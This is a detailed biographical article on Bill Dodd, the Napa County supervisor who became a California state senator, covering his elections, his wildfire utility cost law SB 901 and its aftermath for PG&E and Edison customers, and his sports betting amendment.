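# Bill Dodd: from Napa County supervisor to California state senator

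## Business, county government and election to the Legislature

Bill Dodd is a Democratic politician from Napa, California, who represented the Napa Valley and surrounding areas in the state Legislature from 2014 to 2024. He served one two-year term in the 80-member Assembly and two four-year terms in the 40-member Senate. Before that, he ran a water-treatment company and spent almost 14 years on the Napa County Board of Supervisors, most of them as a Republican. In the Legislature, he wrote laws on subjects including wildfire costs and state agencies' use of generative AI. He called himself a centrist both as a Republican and as a Democrat, and California's election rules played a large part in how a centrist like him got elected to the Legislature.

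### The water business

Dodd, born in 1956, grew up on a small ranch in Napa where his mother raised walnuts and wine grapes. His father worked in water filtration. In Western Growers' *California Assemblyman Bill Dodd* (2015), an interview for a farm trade association, Dodd said he had always wanted to join the family firm. He did so after graduating from California State University, Chico, in 1978. The firm was a franchise of Culligan, a national brand of water softeners and filters. The Dodds expanded it to six counties, partly by acquiring other businesses. According to Chico State's *5 Questions With Senator and Alumnus Bill Dodd* (2022), it became one of the largest full-service Culligan companies in California.

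His father had been active in the industry's trade associations, and Dodd followed him and served as president of both the Pacific Water Quality Association and its national counterpart. He believed the company could not have made its acquisitions without those connections. He bought the business from his father and sold it in 2000, the year he first ran for office.

### Napa County supervisor

A California county board has both legislative and executive powers. Napa's five supervisors, each elected from a district without a party label on the ballot, set the county's budget, pass its ordinances and oversee its departments. The agenda for January 9, 2001, for example, covered residential mental health care, radios for sheriff's patrols, plans for a fire station and flood work near St. Helena (Napa County, 2001). The board also hears land use appeals, which can concern small details. One case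 on its December 2000 agenda concerned whether Shafer Vineyards could receive 105 visitors a week instead of 30 (Napa County, 2000).

A dispute over land use also brought Dodd into politics. Since 1991 the county had regulated erosion from hillside development, including vineyards. Growers worked out an erosion plan with a conservation agency, and only sites with slopes steeper than 30 percent needed a county permit and a full environmental review. In September 1999 the Sierra Club sued. Janet Wells reported in *Chill Factor* that December that the club argued officials were using their own judgment when they approved plans for gentler slopes, and that state law requires a full review whenever they do so. Jeff Redding, the county's planning director, answered that the discretion was deliberate and that the rules had cut potential erosion from 14 tons per acre a year to 2.5.

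Dodd told Western Growers that he saw a "real schism" between agriculture and environmentalists and thought he could bridge it. Kathryn Winter, the District 4 incumbent he challenged in 2000, regarded him as the Chamber of Commerce's candidate, according to a book excerpt by James Conaway on the blog cjonwine (2015). Conaway describes Winter as a moderate environmentalist. She feared that a third candidate, Chris Malan, would split the environmental vote and let Dodd in. Malan, the Sierra Club member who had spurred on the lawsuit, was sure Dodd could not win. In the election on March 7, 2000, Malan came last of the three with 681 votes (10.2%), according to the Green Party's *Christine Malan Runs for Board of Supervisors, 2000*, and Dodd took Winter's seat.

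Biographies differ on whether his county service began in 2000 or 2001. He won the election in 2000 and took office in January 2001. The board's agenda for December 12, 2000, still listed Winter as the District 4 supervisor, while the one for January 9, 2001, listed Dodd. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that keeps records on politicians, also gives his service as 2001 to 2014. The usual figure of 14 years is correct to within a few weeks.

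In February 2001 the county administrator put Dodd forward for Winter's unexpired term on the Metropolitan Transportation Commission, the Bay Area's regional transport agency, according to Napa County's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Supervisors* (2001). By January 2003 he was the board's outgoing chair, according to Napa County's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Supervisors* (2003). He later told Chico State that in his first two years in politics, "I didn't listen enough and I didn't compromise enough."

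Dodd's record is difficult to separate from the board's because any decision needed three of five votes and, by his own account, the supervisors agreed on almost everything. On flood control, for example, staff asked the board in January 2001 to approve another $200,000 for engineering around St. Helena and to budget $100,000 for each of two local projects. The requests were on the consent calendar, a list of routine items that the board usually approves with a single motion, so they are not evidence of any one member's influence. Dodd later chaired the county's flood control district, which gave him a leading role in the work but not sole charge.

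Even more organizations were involved in widening Jameson Canyon Road, the nearly six-mile stretch of Highway 12 that connects Napa with Interstate 80. It was a winding two-lane road with a history of fatal crashes, including one in 2010 that killed a family of four. CEQAnet's *State Route 12 Jameson Canyon Road Widening* describes the state transportation department's plan to make it four lanes with a barrier down the middle, and ABC7 News' *Highway 12 widening project breaks ground* put the cost at $115 million. Napa Valley Register's *Officials kick off Jameson Canyon/Highway 12 widening* reported that Dodd credited a partnership of five regional and state bodies at the groundbreaking. He most likely contributed through one of the five, the Metropolitan Transportation Commission, where he represented Napa.

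The evidence on pensions is mainly Dodd's word. He told the Davis Vanguard, a local news site, that the county had negotiated a second tier of pensions (usually lower benefits for new employees) with both of its bargaining units and had fully funded what it owed. If so, the unions share the credit, since the change came through collective bargaining. He would neither support nor oppose a proposed statewide initiative to let government cut future pension rates. Dodd claimed the most personal credit for a pipeline carrying recycled water to vineyards and golf courses east of Napa. He said in an interview for the Bohemian's *Dodd and Country* that he had begun work on it in 2001 and that it was almost complete 15 years later.

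In *20 years of "growth" is killing Napa*, local preservationist Bill Hocker (2020) argued that Dodd's victory over Winter tilted the board from preservation toward growth. He blamed Dodd for the Jameson Canyon widening, the large Napa Pipe development and rules adopted in 2010 that treated marketing wine to tourists as a farm activity. Hocker was campaigning against Dodd's successor at the time, and he blamed one supervisor for decisions that needed the votes of at least three. Still, Dodd did not disown the board's approach, telling the Bohemian that Napa had the strictest agricultural rules of any farming region in the world and that its 45,000 acres of grapes could grow by a tenth at most.

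### From Republican to Democrat

In 2013, Dodd changed his registration from Republican to Democrat and announced that he would run for the Assembly in a district where Democrats outnumbered Republicans 47.6% to 30.6%.

Dodd gave several reasons for changing parties. He told Western Growers that he was a fiscal conservative who sided with Democrats on most social issues. He also said he had supported a local property tax increase because the county needed revenue, while Republicans opposed any increase for any reason. He spoke to the Davis Vanguard about abortion rights, marriage equality, the shrinking middle class and the treatment of Latino farmworkers. The Bohemian reported that he had called gay marriage the tipping point.

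Dodd's rivals called his departure from the Republican Party opportunism. Dan Wolk, a Democratic member of the Davis City Council, was running for the same Assembly seat. In early 2014 his campaign manager, Will Arnold, sent supporters an email that appeared in Davis Vanguard's *Election Digest*. Arnold wrote that Dodd had been a Republican all his life until just before he announced his candidacy, and pointed out that he had endorsed a Republican, John Munn, for the seat as recently as 2012. The email also listed Dodd's donors. Fourteen people had given him nearly $115,000 in the last days of 2013, including two members of Walmart's founding family and David Crane, a former adviser to Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger. Crane was a registered Democrat, but he wanted to overhaul public pensions, and his political group supported charter schools (publicly funded schools under independent management).

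Dodd insisted that the switch had nothing to do with the Assembly race, but that is hard to accept in full. In the same interview, he said he first thought of running for the Legislature when California opened its primaries, a change voters approved in 2010, so he had considered running before he changed parties. The endorsement of Munn also casts doubt on his account, since the social issues he cited were hardly new in 2013. However, there is little sign that he changed his positions to suit the district. He ran as a business-friendly moderate and said he had always been one. Most likely, he had been drifting away from his party for some years and the race determined when he switched.

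### The 2014 Assembly election

The system that tempted Dodd into the race is the top-two primary. All candidates appear on one ballot, any voter may choose any of them, and the first two go on to November, whatever their party. Parties no longer pick a nominee each. The 4th Assembly District, which took in all of Napa and Lake counties, most of Yolo and parts of three others, had an open seat because term limits barred the incumbent, Democrat Mariko Yamada, from running again. Five candidates divided the June vote as follows:

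| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Dodd | Democratic | 22,168 | 26.4% |
| Charlie Schaupp | Republican | 21,873 | 26.1% |
| Dan Wolk | Democratic | 19,963 | 23.8% |
| Joe Krovoza | Democratic | 14,993 | 17.9% |
| Dustin Call | Republican | 4,939 | 5.9% |

Wolk and Krovoza, the mayor of Davis, were both based in Yolo County. Together they won 41.6% of the vote, far more than Dodd, but neither advanced. The race was even closer on election night. David Greenwald, editor of the Davis Vanguard, reported in *Schaupp and Dodd in Virtual First Place Tie in Assembly Race* (2014) that when counting stopped at 3 a.m., Schaupp led Dodd by one vote and Wolk was 628 votes behind Dodd. Wolk finished first in Yolo County, but Krovoza won many of Davis's progressive neighborhoods.

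In the final count, Wolk missed second place by 1,910 votes. If about one in eight of Krovoza's voters had chosen Wolk instead, two Democrats would have competed in November. Dodd was also lucky, because he finished only 295 votes ahead of Schaupp while a second Republican drew almost 5,000. If only one candidate from Davis and one Republican had run, Dodd could have come third.

Wolk's elimination made the rest of the year much easier for Dodd. Instead of dividing the Democratic vote with a rival whom organized labor was backing heavily, he faced Schaupp as the only Democrat on the ballot, in a district where fewer than 26% of voters were by then registered Republicans. In IVN's *Calif. Assembly Candidate Bill Dodd Weighs In on Top-Two, Water Issues* (2014), Dodd said that a race between two Democrats would have put the new system to the test, "but I am happy we didn't have to go there!"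 He also said that a moderate like him could never have won a partisan primary. That is plausible but unproven. He did outpoll every other Democrat in June, but the totals don't show how many of his votes came from Republicans and independents.

MapLight (2014), a nonprofit that tracks political money, counted $1.28 million in independent expenditures on the three Democrats in the primary. This is spending by outside groups that do not coordinate with the candidates they help, and it is exempt from the limits on direct donations. According to Greenwald, Opportunity PAC, a labor-funded committee, spent about half a million dollars supporting Wolk and opposing Dodd, and another committee, FairPAC, spent similar amounts on the opposite side. Greenwald later described Dodd's outside backers as business interests and the unions' flyers as highly deceptive. Dodd said he was baffled by the unions'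 hostility, since he had been through 17 labor negotiations as a supervisor without an impasse.

Fundraising was far more lopsided in the fall. By early September, Dodd's campaign had raised $896,500. The wine companies Caymus Vineyards and Jackson Family Enterprises were among its top contributors. Schaupp had $18,400, most of it from personal loans. Dodd won with 61.6% of the vote, 70,598 to 43,981.

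### Two years in the Assembly

Dodd took his Assembly seat on December 1, 2014, and the governor appointed Alfredo Pedroza, a Democrat, to finish his term as supervisor, according to Lake County News' *Governor appoints new member of Napa County Board of Supervisors*. Dodd told Western Growers that he had become good at getting three votes on the county board and would now need 41, a majority of the Assembly.

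In 2015 Dodd sat on committees that matched his background: agriculture, water and parks, transportation, business and professions, and rules. That December he became chair of the Agriculture Committee, a post the Bohemian said had always gone to members from the Central Valley. Assembly speaker Toni Atkins chose him with the approval of the incoming speaker, Anthony Rendon. Dodd pointed out that both were progressives, and he thought they had picked him for his ability to balance business and environmental interests.

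Dodd and state senator Mike McGuire took credit for $400 million in the budget for career and technical education. Dodd also chaired a select committee on wine, and in early 2016 he was writing a bill to make every sale of water rights or supplies in California a public record. He argued that buyers and sellers were dealing "in the shadows" and that open prices would help lawmakers judge larger water projects. He broke with Governor Jerry Brown over the largest of these, opposing the plan for two tunnels to carry water south from the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta because of the cost and the danger to a fragile ecosystem.

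### The 2016 and 2020 Senate elections

In July 2015, seven months into his first Assembly term, Dodd declared for the State Senate seat that Lois Wolk was leaving because of term limits. His main opponent was Yamada, his predecessor in the Assembly, and this time he faced another Democrat in the November general election.

Dodd started the Senate race with much more money than Yamada. He had more than $400,000 left over from 2014 and added nearly half a million in 2015. An early comparison in Davis Vanguard's *Dodd with a Huge Money Advantage in the State Senate Race* gave him $875,000 in the bank, against $158,000 for Yamada. By the end of the June primary, according to Rafu Shimpo's *Yamada in Tight Race with Fellow Democrat*, combined spending was just over $4 million for Dodd and just over $400,000 for Yamada. Dodd's total probably includes spending by outside groups, because it is far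 more than his campaign had in the bank.

Yamada's main argument was about where that money came from. She called Dodd's campaign part of the "rise of the corporate Democrats" and set up a website about his wealthy supporters. One group that spent on his behalf, Californians for Jobs and a Strong Economy, was funded by companies including the oil producer Chevron and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility whose wildfire costs Dodd would take up in 2018.

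EdVoice, an advocacy group with close ties to the charter-school movement, also backed Dodd. Greenwald reported in Davis Vanguard's *EdVoice with an IE for Dodd* that the group had spent $240,000 barely a month into the campaign. Its donors included the investor Arthur Rock, who had given it $1 million, and Carrie Walton Penner, one of the Walmart heirs who had supported Dodd directly in 2013. EdVoice had spent heavily against Yamada in 2008, when she first won her Assembly seat, and Greenwald suspected it wanted revenge. Dodd called the feud unfortunate, noted that the California Teachers Association was neutral, and blamed the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling for making unlimited outside spending legal. He also said he was grateful that EdVoice's campaign had stayed positive.

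The endorsements fit Yamada's description less well than the money did. Labor was divided. The state council of the Service Employees International Union, a large public-employee union local and the California Nurses Association backed Yamada, while the California Labor Federation and the Teamsters backed Dodd. The Democratic establishment mostly favored Dodd, who had the support of Governor Brown, U.S. Senator Dianne Feinstein, Lieutenant Governor Gavin Newsom, Attorney General Kamala Harris and 15 state senators, including Lois Wolk. Yamada had the state's controller, treasurer and insurance commissioner, as well as the California League of Conservation Voters. Dodd's support extended beyond business, though the unions and officeholders who endorsed him did not pay for most of the campaign mail.

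In June Dodd led with 37.4% to Yamada's 29.9%. A Republican, Greg Coppes, took 22.6%, and a third Democrat, Gabe Griess, who later endorsed Dodd, took 10.2%. Coppes's elimination left Republican voters to choose between Yamada and Dodd, who had been a Republican until recently. Dodd won in November with 58.1%, or 207,927 votes to 149,701. Yolo County's *Bill Dodd (D)* gives official results showing that he lost Yamada's home county by 58.6% to 41.4%.

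Dodd won re-election more easily in 2020. His only opponents in the March primary were three write-in candidates, and he received 98.6% of the vote. Under the top-two rules, the runner-up still advances, so Carlos Santamaria, a Republican with 2,126 write-in votes, faced Dodd in November. Dodd won with 68.4%, according to *Bill Dodd*, an entry in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

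## The 2018 wildfire and utility law

Dodd's most consequential law, Senate Bill 901 of 2018, gave California a way to shift part of the cost of wildfires started by a utility's power lines from its shareholders to its customers. It also added safety rules and money for fire prevention. The cost provisions apply to investor-owned utilities, which are power companies owned by shareholders. The largest is PG&E. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates these utilities' rates and decides which of their costs customers pay.

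### The 2017 fires and the liability rule

In October 2017, at least 17 fires in Northern California killed 44 people, according to SCVNews, and several of them started in Dodd's Senate district. The worst was the Tubbs Fire, which burned from Calistoga to Santa Rosa, killed 22 people and destroyed more than 3,300 homes in Sonoma County. By August 2018, state investigators had found that PG&E's equipment started 12 of the major October fires and that the company had violated safety codes in eight of those, according to The Press Democrat's *California lawmakers drop wildfire utility liability protection plan*. They had not yet announced a cause for the Tubbs Fire. Total damage estimates ranged from $10 billion to $14.5 billion. PG&E expected to owe at least $2.5 billion and had about $840 million in liability insurance.

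The company faced such large claims because of inverse condemnation, a California legal doctrine that makes a utility pay for property damage its equipment causes, even if it was not negligent. The doctrine is based on the state constitution's protection of private property. The CPUC decides separately whether the utility can recover the money from its customers, and that decision depends on how the company behaved. A utility can therefore owe fire victims billions of dollars without being sure it can recover any of it through rates.

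PG&E lobbied for 10 months to change the doctrine, arguing that it was harsher than the law in other states and put the company at risk of bankruptcy. In July 2018, Governor Jerry Brown proposed a milder change, under which judges would have considered whether a utility had acted reasonably before awarding damages. Cities, counties, insurers, trial lawyers and people who had lost their homes fought the proposal, although Brown and other officials said that no new law would change liability for the 2017 fires.

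### From power shutoffs to a conference committee

SB 901 began as a much smaller bill. Dodd introduced it on January 16, 2018, and an early version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2018) amended just two sections of state law, covering when to switch off power lines in dangerous weather and the use of reclosers, devices that automatically restart a line after a fault. Reclosers prevent many small blackouts, but restarting a line that has fallen into dry grass can start a fire. Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric routinely reprogrammed theirs in fire season. PG&E was only testing the practice in 2017, and some of its reclosers near the October fires would try up to three times to restart a line.

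The bill required utilities to explain when they would cut power, what risks this posed to customers and how they would warn those customers. According to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 901* (2018), the three big investor-owned utilities supported it, as did firefighters and the CPUC's own ratepayer advocates, and nobody had registered opposition. The committee's staff warned that it overlapped with a pending CPUC order and with another of Dodd's bills, SB 1088. SB 1088 was potentially worth far more to the utilities because, once the CPUC found that a company had substantially complied with its safety plan, the work covered by the plan would count as reasonable and prudent in later proceedings.

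The Senate passed SB 901 by 39-0 in May, and the Assembly passed an amended version by 69-1 on July 5. The Senate rejected the Assembly's version by 0-35 the same day, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2018). The rejection was almost certainly procedural, since no senator had opposed the bill five weeks earlier. When the two houses disagree on a text, they can send it to a joint conference committee, which writes a final version for each house to accept or reject. The rejection let lawmakers turn a bill about power shutoffs into one about the whole cost of wildfires, with less than two months of the session left.

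Dodd and Chris Holden, a Democratic Assembly member from Pasadena, chaired the committee of six Democrats and four Republicans. After heated hearings in August, Dodd announced that it would leave inverse condemnation alone because there was neither the political will nor the time to examine it properly. He argued that the state could keep utilities accountable and solvent without changing the doctrine. His decision denied PG&E the change it most wanted and won over some of the bill's most likely opponents. The California State Association of Counties had been "staunchly opposed" to weakening the doctrine, according to its *California Lawmakers Announce Bold Legislation to Address Wildfire Prevention and Resiliency* (2018), and went on to support the bill.

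The committee approved the text 7-1 on August 28, three days before the deadline, with one member absent and Chad Mayes, a Republican, abstaining. KQED noted that the final report was full of handwritten edits. Mayes complained that staff had written it "in a back room" and finished it minutes before the meeting, according to The Press Democrat's *California lawmakers finalize major wildfire response bill*. Hannah-Beth Jackson, a Democrat who voted for it, was also unhappy with the process. Dodd called the result "the best that we could do."

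On August 31 the Senate passed the bill 29-4 and the Assembly passed it 49-14, with 17 Assembly members not voting. Brown signed it on September 21.

### How the law divides wildfire costs

SB 901 did not change victims' claims against utilities, but it changed how the costs of those claims are handled after a utility has paid them. For the 2017 fires, this process has three steps.

The CPUC first decides which of the utility's costs are "just and reasonable," the ordinary test for utility rates. Customers pay the costs that pass, and the CPUC disallows the rest, which shareholders normally pay.

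The next step, which was new, requires the CPUC to examine the company's finances and determine the most the company can pay "without harming ratepayers or materially impacting" its ability to provide safe service (Public.Law, *Public Utilities Code section 451.2*). This maximum is known as the customer harm threshold, and the calculation as the stress test. The CPUC cannot disallow more than this amount, so customers pay any excess, even though the utility failed to show that those costs were reasonable.

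Finally, the utility can ask to cover the customers' share with recovery bonds, a process called securitization. The bonds pay the costs at once, and customers repay them over many years through a charge on their bills. A separate company owned by the utility sells the bonds and uses the proceeds to buy the right to collect the charge. Because the CPUC cannot revoke the charge and must adjust it if collections fall short, investors accept terms more favorable to the utility than those on its ordinary financing.

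The following invented figures show how the threshold works for two utilities with the same fire costs and the same conduct, one of them financially strong and the other weak:

| Invented example | Strong utility | Weak utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fire costs after insurance | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Just and reasonable costs | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Disallowed costs before the stress test | $6 billion | $6 billion |
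| Customer harm threshold | $8 billion | $5 billion |
| Shareholders pay | $6 billion | $5 billion |
| Customers pay | $4 billion | $5 billion |

The weak utility's customers pay $1 billion more, even though its conduct was no better than the other utility's. PG&E estimated that each $1 billion in bonds would cost the average residential customer about $5 a year.

For fires from 2019 onward, the law set no threshold but gave the CPUC a longer list of factors to weigh when judging whether costs are reasonable. The California Senate's *Wildfire Conference Committee Outline* (2018) mentioned the severity of the utility's conduct, its record on fire protection, extreme weather and other causes outside its control. Neither set of rules covered fires that started in 2018. The committee left those to a new commission, which was to study how the state should pay for wildfire damage.

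### Prevention and safety plans

The law also tried to make fires less likely. It set aside $1 billion for work such as thinning forests and clearing brush. The money came from the state's Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund at $200 million a year for five years, according to CSAC's *SB 901*. Small landowners got exemptions from some logging and environmental rules so that they could remove more small and medium-sized trees. The Nature Conservancy expected this part of the law to restore forests soundly, but the Sierra Club opposed the bill because it allowed too many exemptions from the state's main environmental law.

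A 2016 law by Senator Jerry Hill, a Democrat from San Mateo, already required utilities to file wildfire mitigation plans every year. SB 901 required fuller plans and made each company hire an independent evaluator to check whether it was following its plan and to assess its safety culture. It also barred utilities from using customers' money for executive salaries or bonuses and, according to SCVNews, doubled the penalties for those at fault in a fire. Utilities still file the plans, which include the power shutoffs that were the subject of Dodd's original bill, as described in CPUC's *Wildfire and Wildfire Safety*.

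### The bailout dispute

Hill became the bill's most prominent critic. He argued that PG&E had invested less in prevention than other utilities and would now recoup its losses. "This bill rewards their bad behavior," he said, according to KQED's *California Legislature Passes Major Reforms to Wildfire Law*. Some ratepayer groups and large corporate power users agreed with him. A spokesman for the Western States Petroleum Association, whose members buy a lot of electricity, said the bill protected "one bad actor."

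Dodd replied that a bankruptcy would be worse for everyone. He said victims with little or no insurance would probably not recover their losses. The bill's supporters also warned that rates would jump as the company restructured. Patrick McCallum, a lobbyist who had lost his own home in the Tubbs Fire and led a coalition of victims and trial lawyers, backed the bill too. He thought it fairly balanced protecting customers with keeping utilities solvent.

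PG&E had helped fund a group that spent money on Dodd's behalf in 2016, which made it easy to accuse him of favoritism. The outcome only partly supports that accusation. PG&E endorsed the final bill and stood to gain more from the stress test than any other utility, but it had wanted inverse condemnation repealed and did not get even Brown's softer version. The other two big utilities were also unhappy with the bill. San Diego Gas & Electric's representative told the committee that it left great uncertainty about how financial markets would react, and Southern California Edison's said the plan for recovering costs lacked clarity.

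Hill's objection was strongest on the threshold, which depends on what a company can afford and so gives the most relief to the utility in the worst financial shape, whatever the cause. Dodd argued that customers cannot easily switch to another power company and will pay for a failing one in some form. Both points are sound, and the choice between them depends on how likely bankruptcy was and whether the law could prevent it.

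### The Camp Fire and PG&E's bankruptcy

On November 8, 2018, less than seven weeks after Brown signed SB 901, a PG&E transmission line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

The 2018 Camp Fire was not covered by the law's stress test, which applied only to 2017 fires, or by its new rules, which began in 2019. The timing was partly bad luck, but the conference committee had known that 2018 was already a severe fire year and had postponed deciding how to treat that year's fires. It is also unclear whether a broader law would have saved PG&E, because the stress test could begin only after the company applied to recover its costs, and investors could not know how much the CPUC would allow.

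SB 901's main financial effect has been on the costs of the 2017 fires. Within a year, lawmakers concluded that it was not enough to reassure investors about future fires. In July 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, written by Holden, that set up a Wildfire Fund to pay claims from later fires. According to the California Assembly's *SB 254* (2025), the fund was designed to have about $21 billion, with utility shareholders and customers contributing equally.

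### PG&E's bonds and the Customer Credit Trust

Dodd had promoted the law as a way to avoid bankruptcy, but PG&E was already bankrupt when it applied to use the stress test in April 2020. It emerged from bankruptcy that July. In April 2021 the CPUC found that $7.5 billion of the company's 2017 fire costs qualified, and the next month it approved the bonds. PG&E said the bonds would help it retire about $6 billion of debt and speed up its final payments to fire victims, according to Utility Dive.

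The bonds added a charge of $394 million a year to customers' bills for 30 years, or about $11.8 billion in all. PG&E agreed to set up a Customer Credit Trust with shareholders' money to pay for a monthly credit on customers' bills that is meant to cancel the charge. PG&E was to put in $1 billion in 2021, another $1 billion by March 31, 2024, and nearly $7.6 billion over the following years, as it used tax deductions that belonged to its shareholders. These contributions come to about $9.6 billion, so the trust has to earn the rest by investing. If the trust is running short in 2040, the CPUC can demand up to $775 million more.

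SB 901 did not require such a trust, and under Dodd's law alone, customers could have paid the whole charge. The rule that the deal must be "neutral, on average" for customers came from the 2019 law and from the CPUC's conditions for PG&E's exit from bankruptcy.

The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, put the chance that the trust would run short at 40% and the average cost to customers in that case at nearly $2 billion. PG&E put the chance at 16% and the amount at risk at $20 million to $30 million. The dollar figures are not directly comparable, because PG&E's is a present value, which counts losses decades away at much less than their face amount, but the gap is still very large. TURN's legal director, Tom Long, also objected that utilities normally securitize costs that customers owe anyway, while these were supposed to fall on shareholders alone. PG&E answered that the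 bonds would improve its credit and so lower the cost of future safety work for customers. The CPUC sided with PG&E, judging the risk of a shortfall "real but not significant."

In February 2024, a month before its second $1 billion payment to the trust was due, PG&E asked to pay $350 million on time and delay the other $650 million. It blamed slow progress on a separate deal involving its power plants, a deal the CPUC rejected that May. TURN was surprised that the payment had depended on another transaction. It forecast that the trust would run out of money in early 2025, and it wanted PG&E to guarantee the trust for the full 30 years. PG&E replied that TURN had overestimated withdrawals and that it would pay the deferred money immediately if a shortfall occurred. These arguments appear in the CPUC's June 2025 draft ruling, *Decision Approving Modification of Ordering Paragraph 3 of Decision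 21-04-030* (2025).

In its final ruling on July 31, 2025, the CPUC allowed the delay but made PG&E compensate the trust at the company's authorized rate of return. The Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility, an advocacy group that had pressed for better terms, calculated that this raised the payment for a one-year delay from the $13.76 million PG&E had offered to $50.48 million, according to the CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility* (2025). TURN did not get its guarantee, but the CPUC accepted much of its argument, finding that the delay made the trust less likely to end its 30 years with money left, as quoted in the CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network*.

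PG&E had made all of the upfront payments by the end of 2025. In its second-quarter accounts, PG&E (2026) reported that the trust held $553 million on June 30, 2026, down from $804 million six months earlier, while $7.0 billion of the bonds remained outstanding. If the balance kept falling at that rate, the trust would be empty in a little over a year. The rate may change, however, because PG&E must contribute more as it uses its tax deductions, and those contributions may not arrive evenly. The credits now depend on PG&E earning enough taxable profit to keep paying in.

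In the first half of 2026, the credits still canceled the charges. Hill's prediction that customers would cover PG&E's losses has therefore not come true for these bonds, largely because of protections added after SB 901. But customers have taken on the risk of a shortfall, and the bonds are only four years old, so it is too early to know whether TURN's estimate or PG&E's was closer.

### Southern California Edison and the Thomas Fire

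Southern California Edison's customers have no such trust. In August 2025, the CPUC's *Decision Approving Financing Order* (2025) let the company issue about $1.629 billion of bonds under SB 901 for the Thomas Fire of December 2017 and the mudslide that followed in Montecito. Edison did not need the stress test because the CPUC had already accepted $1.398 billion of its costs as just and reasonable in an earlier settlement. That was about 60% of the costs Edison had recorded after receiving about $1 billion from insurance and other parties. Customers would not pay the rest, which was more than $900 million. The remaining $231 million of the bonds covers interest and the cost of issuing them.

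Customers will repay these bonds in full through a charge on their bills, except for households in two discount programs for lower-income customers. The CPUC estimated that the bonds would save customers about $606 million compared with ordinary utility financing. This is the least contentious use of Dodd's law, since customers already owed the money and the bonds made it cheaper to pay. But the law's fast process limited outside scrutiny. Edison asked for a decision within 120 days. TURN protested but then withdrew, saying it could not prepare meaningful testimony in time.

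### Dodd's other wildfire bills

Brown signed another of Dodd's bills, SB 894, on the same day as SB 901. SB 894 requires insurers to offer to renew homeowners' policies for at least the next two renewal periods after a disaster, according to Verisk's *California wildfires spark state insurance legislation*. Owners who lose a home in a declared emergency can also combine their coverage for the house with their coverage for other structures, which helps those who had underinsured the house. The law extended coverage for living expenses too.

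Two bills from Dodd's last session dealt with preventing fires. SB 504 concerned defensible space, the area around a building that owners in fire-prone places must keep clear of flammable material. SB 310 allowed the state to make agreements with federally recognized Native American tribes so that they could practice cultural burning, their traditional use of controlled fire to manage land, without the usual state permits.

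## Committee chairmanship, legislative record and departure in 2024

For most of his eight years in the Senate, Dodd chaired the Governmental Organization Committee, which handles bills on alcohol and gambling. The California State Senate's *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* says the committee also covers horse racing, the structure of state government, the National Guard, disaster response and the use of state-controlled land. Alcohol and disaster response mattered a great deal in Dodd's district, which was known for its wineries and had been badly damaged by fire in 2017.

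Dodd began his Senate career as a member of the Governmental Organization Committee, which Steve Glazer chaired, and as chair of the Banking and Financial Institutions Committee. According to Lake County News' *Sen. Dodd named banking and finance chair*, he had just introduced a bill in response to the scandal in which Wells Fargo opened accounts without customers' consent. The bill would have stopped companies from using arbitration clauses in fraudulently created contracts to keep victims out of court. Dodd was chairing Governmental Organization by March 13, 2018, according to the agenda for the committee's *Tribal-State Gaming Compact Between the State of California and the Elk Valley* (2018).

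The Senate's leader, the president pro tem, appoints committee members at the start of each two-year session. Chairs have less control over bills than their counterparts in Congress, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, but they decide when the committee hears a bill and oversee the staff analysis. The analysis explains what the bill would change, lists its supporters and opponents, and often points out weaknesses. Johnson reported in *Healdsburg Democrat Mike McGuire appointed to a top California Senate leadership post* that the post also enabled Dodd to lobby for millions of dollars for mutual aid, the system through which fire departments send crews to help one another.

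Dodd's other committees covered energy and utilities, transportation, insurance, and business and professions. Vote Smart also lists him as co-chair of a select committee on the wine industry and former chair of another on wildfires and climate change. Select committees study a subject but do not normally vote on bills.

### Sports betting

Dodd's most ambitious gambling proposal was to legalize sports betting. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the federal ban in May 2018, but California still needed to amend its constitution, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house and then voter approval. Dodd introduced Senate Constitutional Amendment 6 (SCA 6) in June 2019, with Adam Gray, a Democratic Assembly member from Merced, as principal coauthor. The first version would only have let the Legislature authorize betting later. In May 2020, Dodd and Gray replaced it with a detailed plan for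 that November's ballot.

The plan allowed people aged 21 or older to bet at tribal casinos, at certain racetracks in four counties, and online through companies working for either. According to the text on LegiScan, racetracks would pay a 10% tax on bets placed on site, and the rate for online betting was 15%. Both rates applied to what was left after paying winners. Some estimates put the revenue at up to $700 million a year, and supporters hoped this would appeal to lawmakers facing a pandemic budget shortfall.

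The measure also tried to settle an older dispute between tribes and cardrooms, which are licensed businesses where customers play cards for money. Tribes have the exclusive right to offer casino games in which players bet against a bank. Cardrooms offer versions of blackjack in which players take turns as dealer, and they argue that these are not banked games. SCA 6 would have written the cardrooms' position into the constitution, provided that every player was offered a turn as dealer. In return, tribes could have added craps and roulette.

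Many tribes opposed that exchange. In a letter to Dodd and Gray, dozens of tribal leaders called the proposal another "broken promise," according to KHSU's *Supporters of Sports Gambling Legalization Halt Effort for 2020 Ballot Measure* (2020). James Siva, chairman of the California Nations Indian Gaming Association, said that it rewarded cardrooms for breaking the law and that online betting would threaten physical casinos and benefit out-of-state companies. Cardrooms supported the measure, as did cities that depend on their taxes, including Commerce, Inglewood and Colma.

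Dodd canceled a hearing set for June 23, 2020, two days before the deadline for the November ballot. He blamed the late start, the difficulty of negotiating by phone and video during the pandemic, and the cardroom provision, which he thought had made the measure harder to pass. He was probably right about the provision, but removing it would not have answered Siva's objection to online betting. His chairmanship was also of limited help, since he needed a two-thirds vote in both houses and many of the tribes he hoped to bring into the new market opposed him.

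Dodd said he would keep working toward a measure for 2022. Tribes were already pursuing their own, which would have allowed betting only in person and made it easier to sue cardrooms. In November 2022, voters rejected both that measure and a rival one for online betting.

### Tribal compacts and brewpubs

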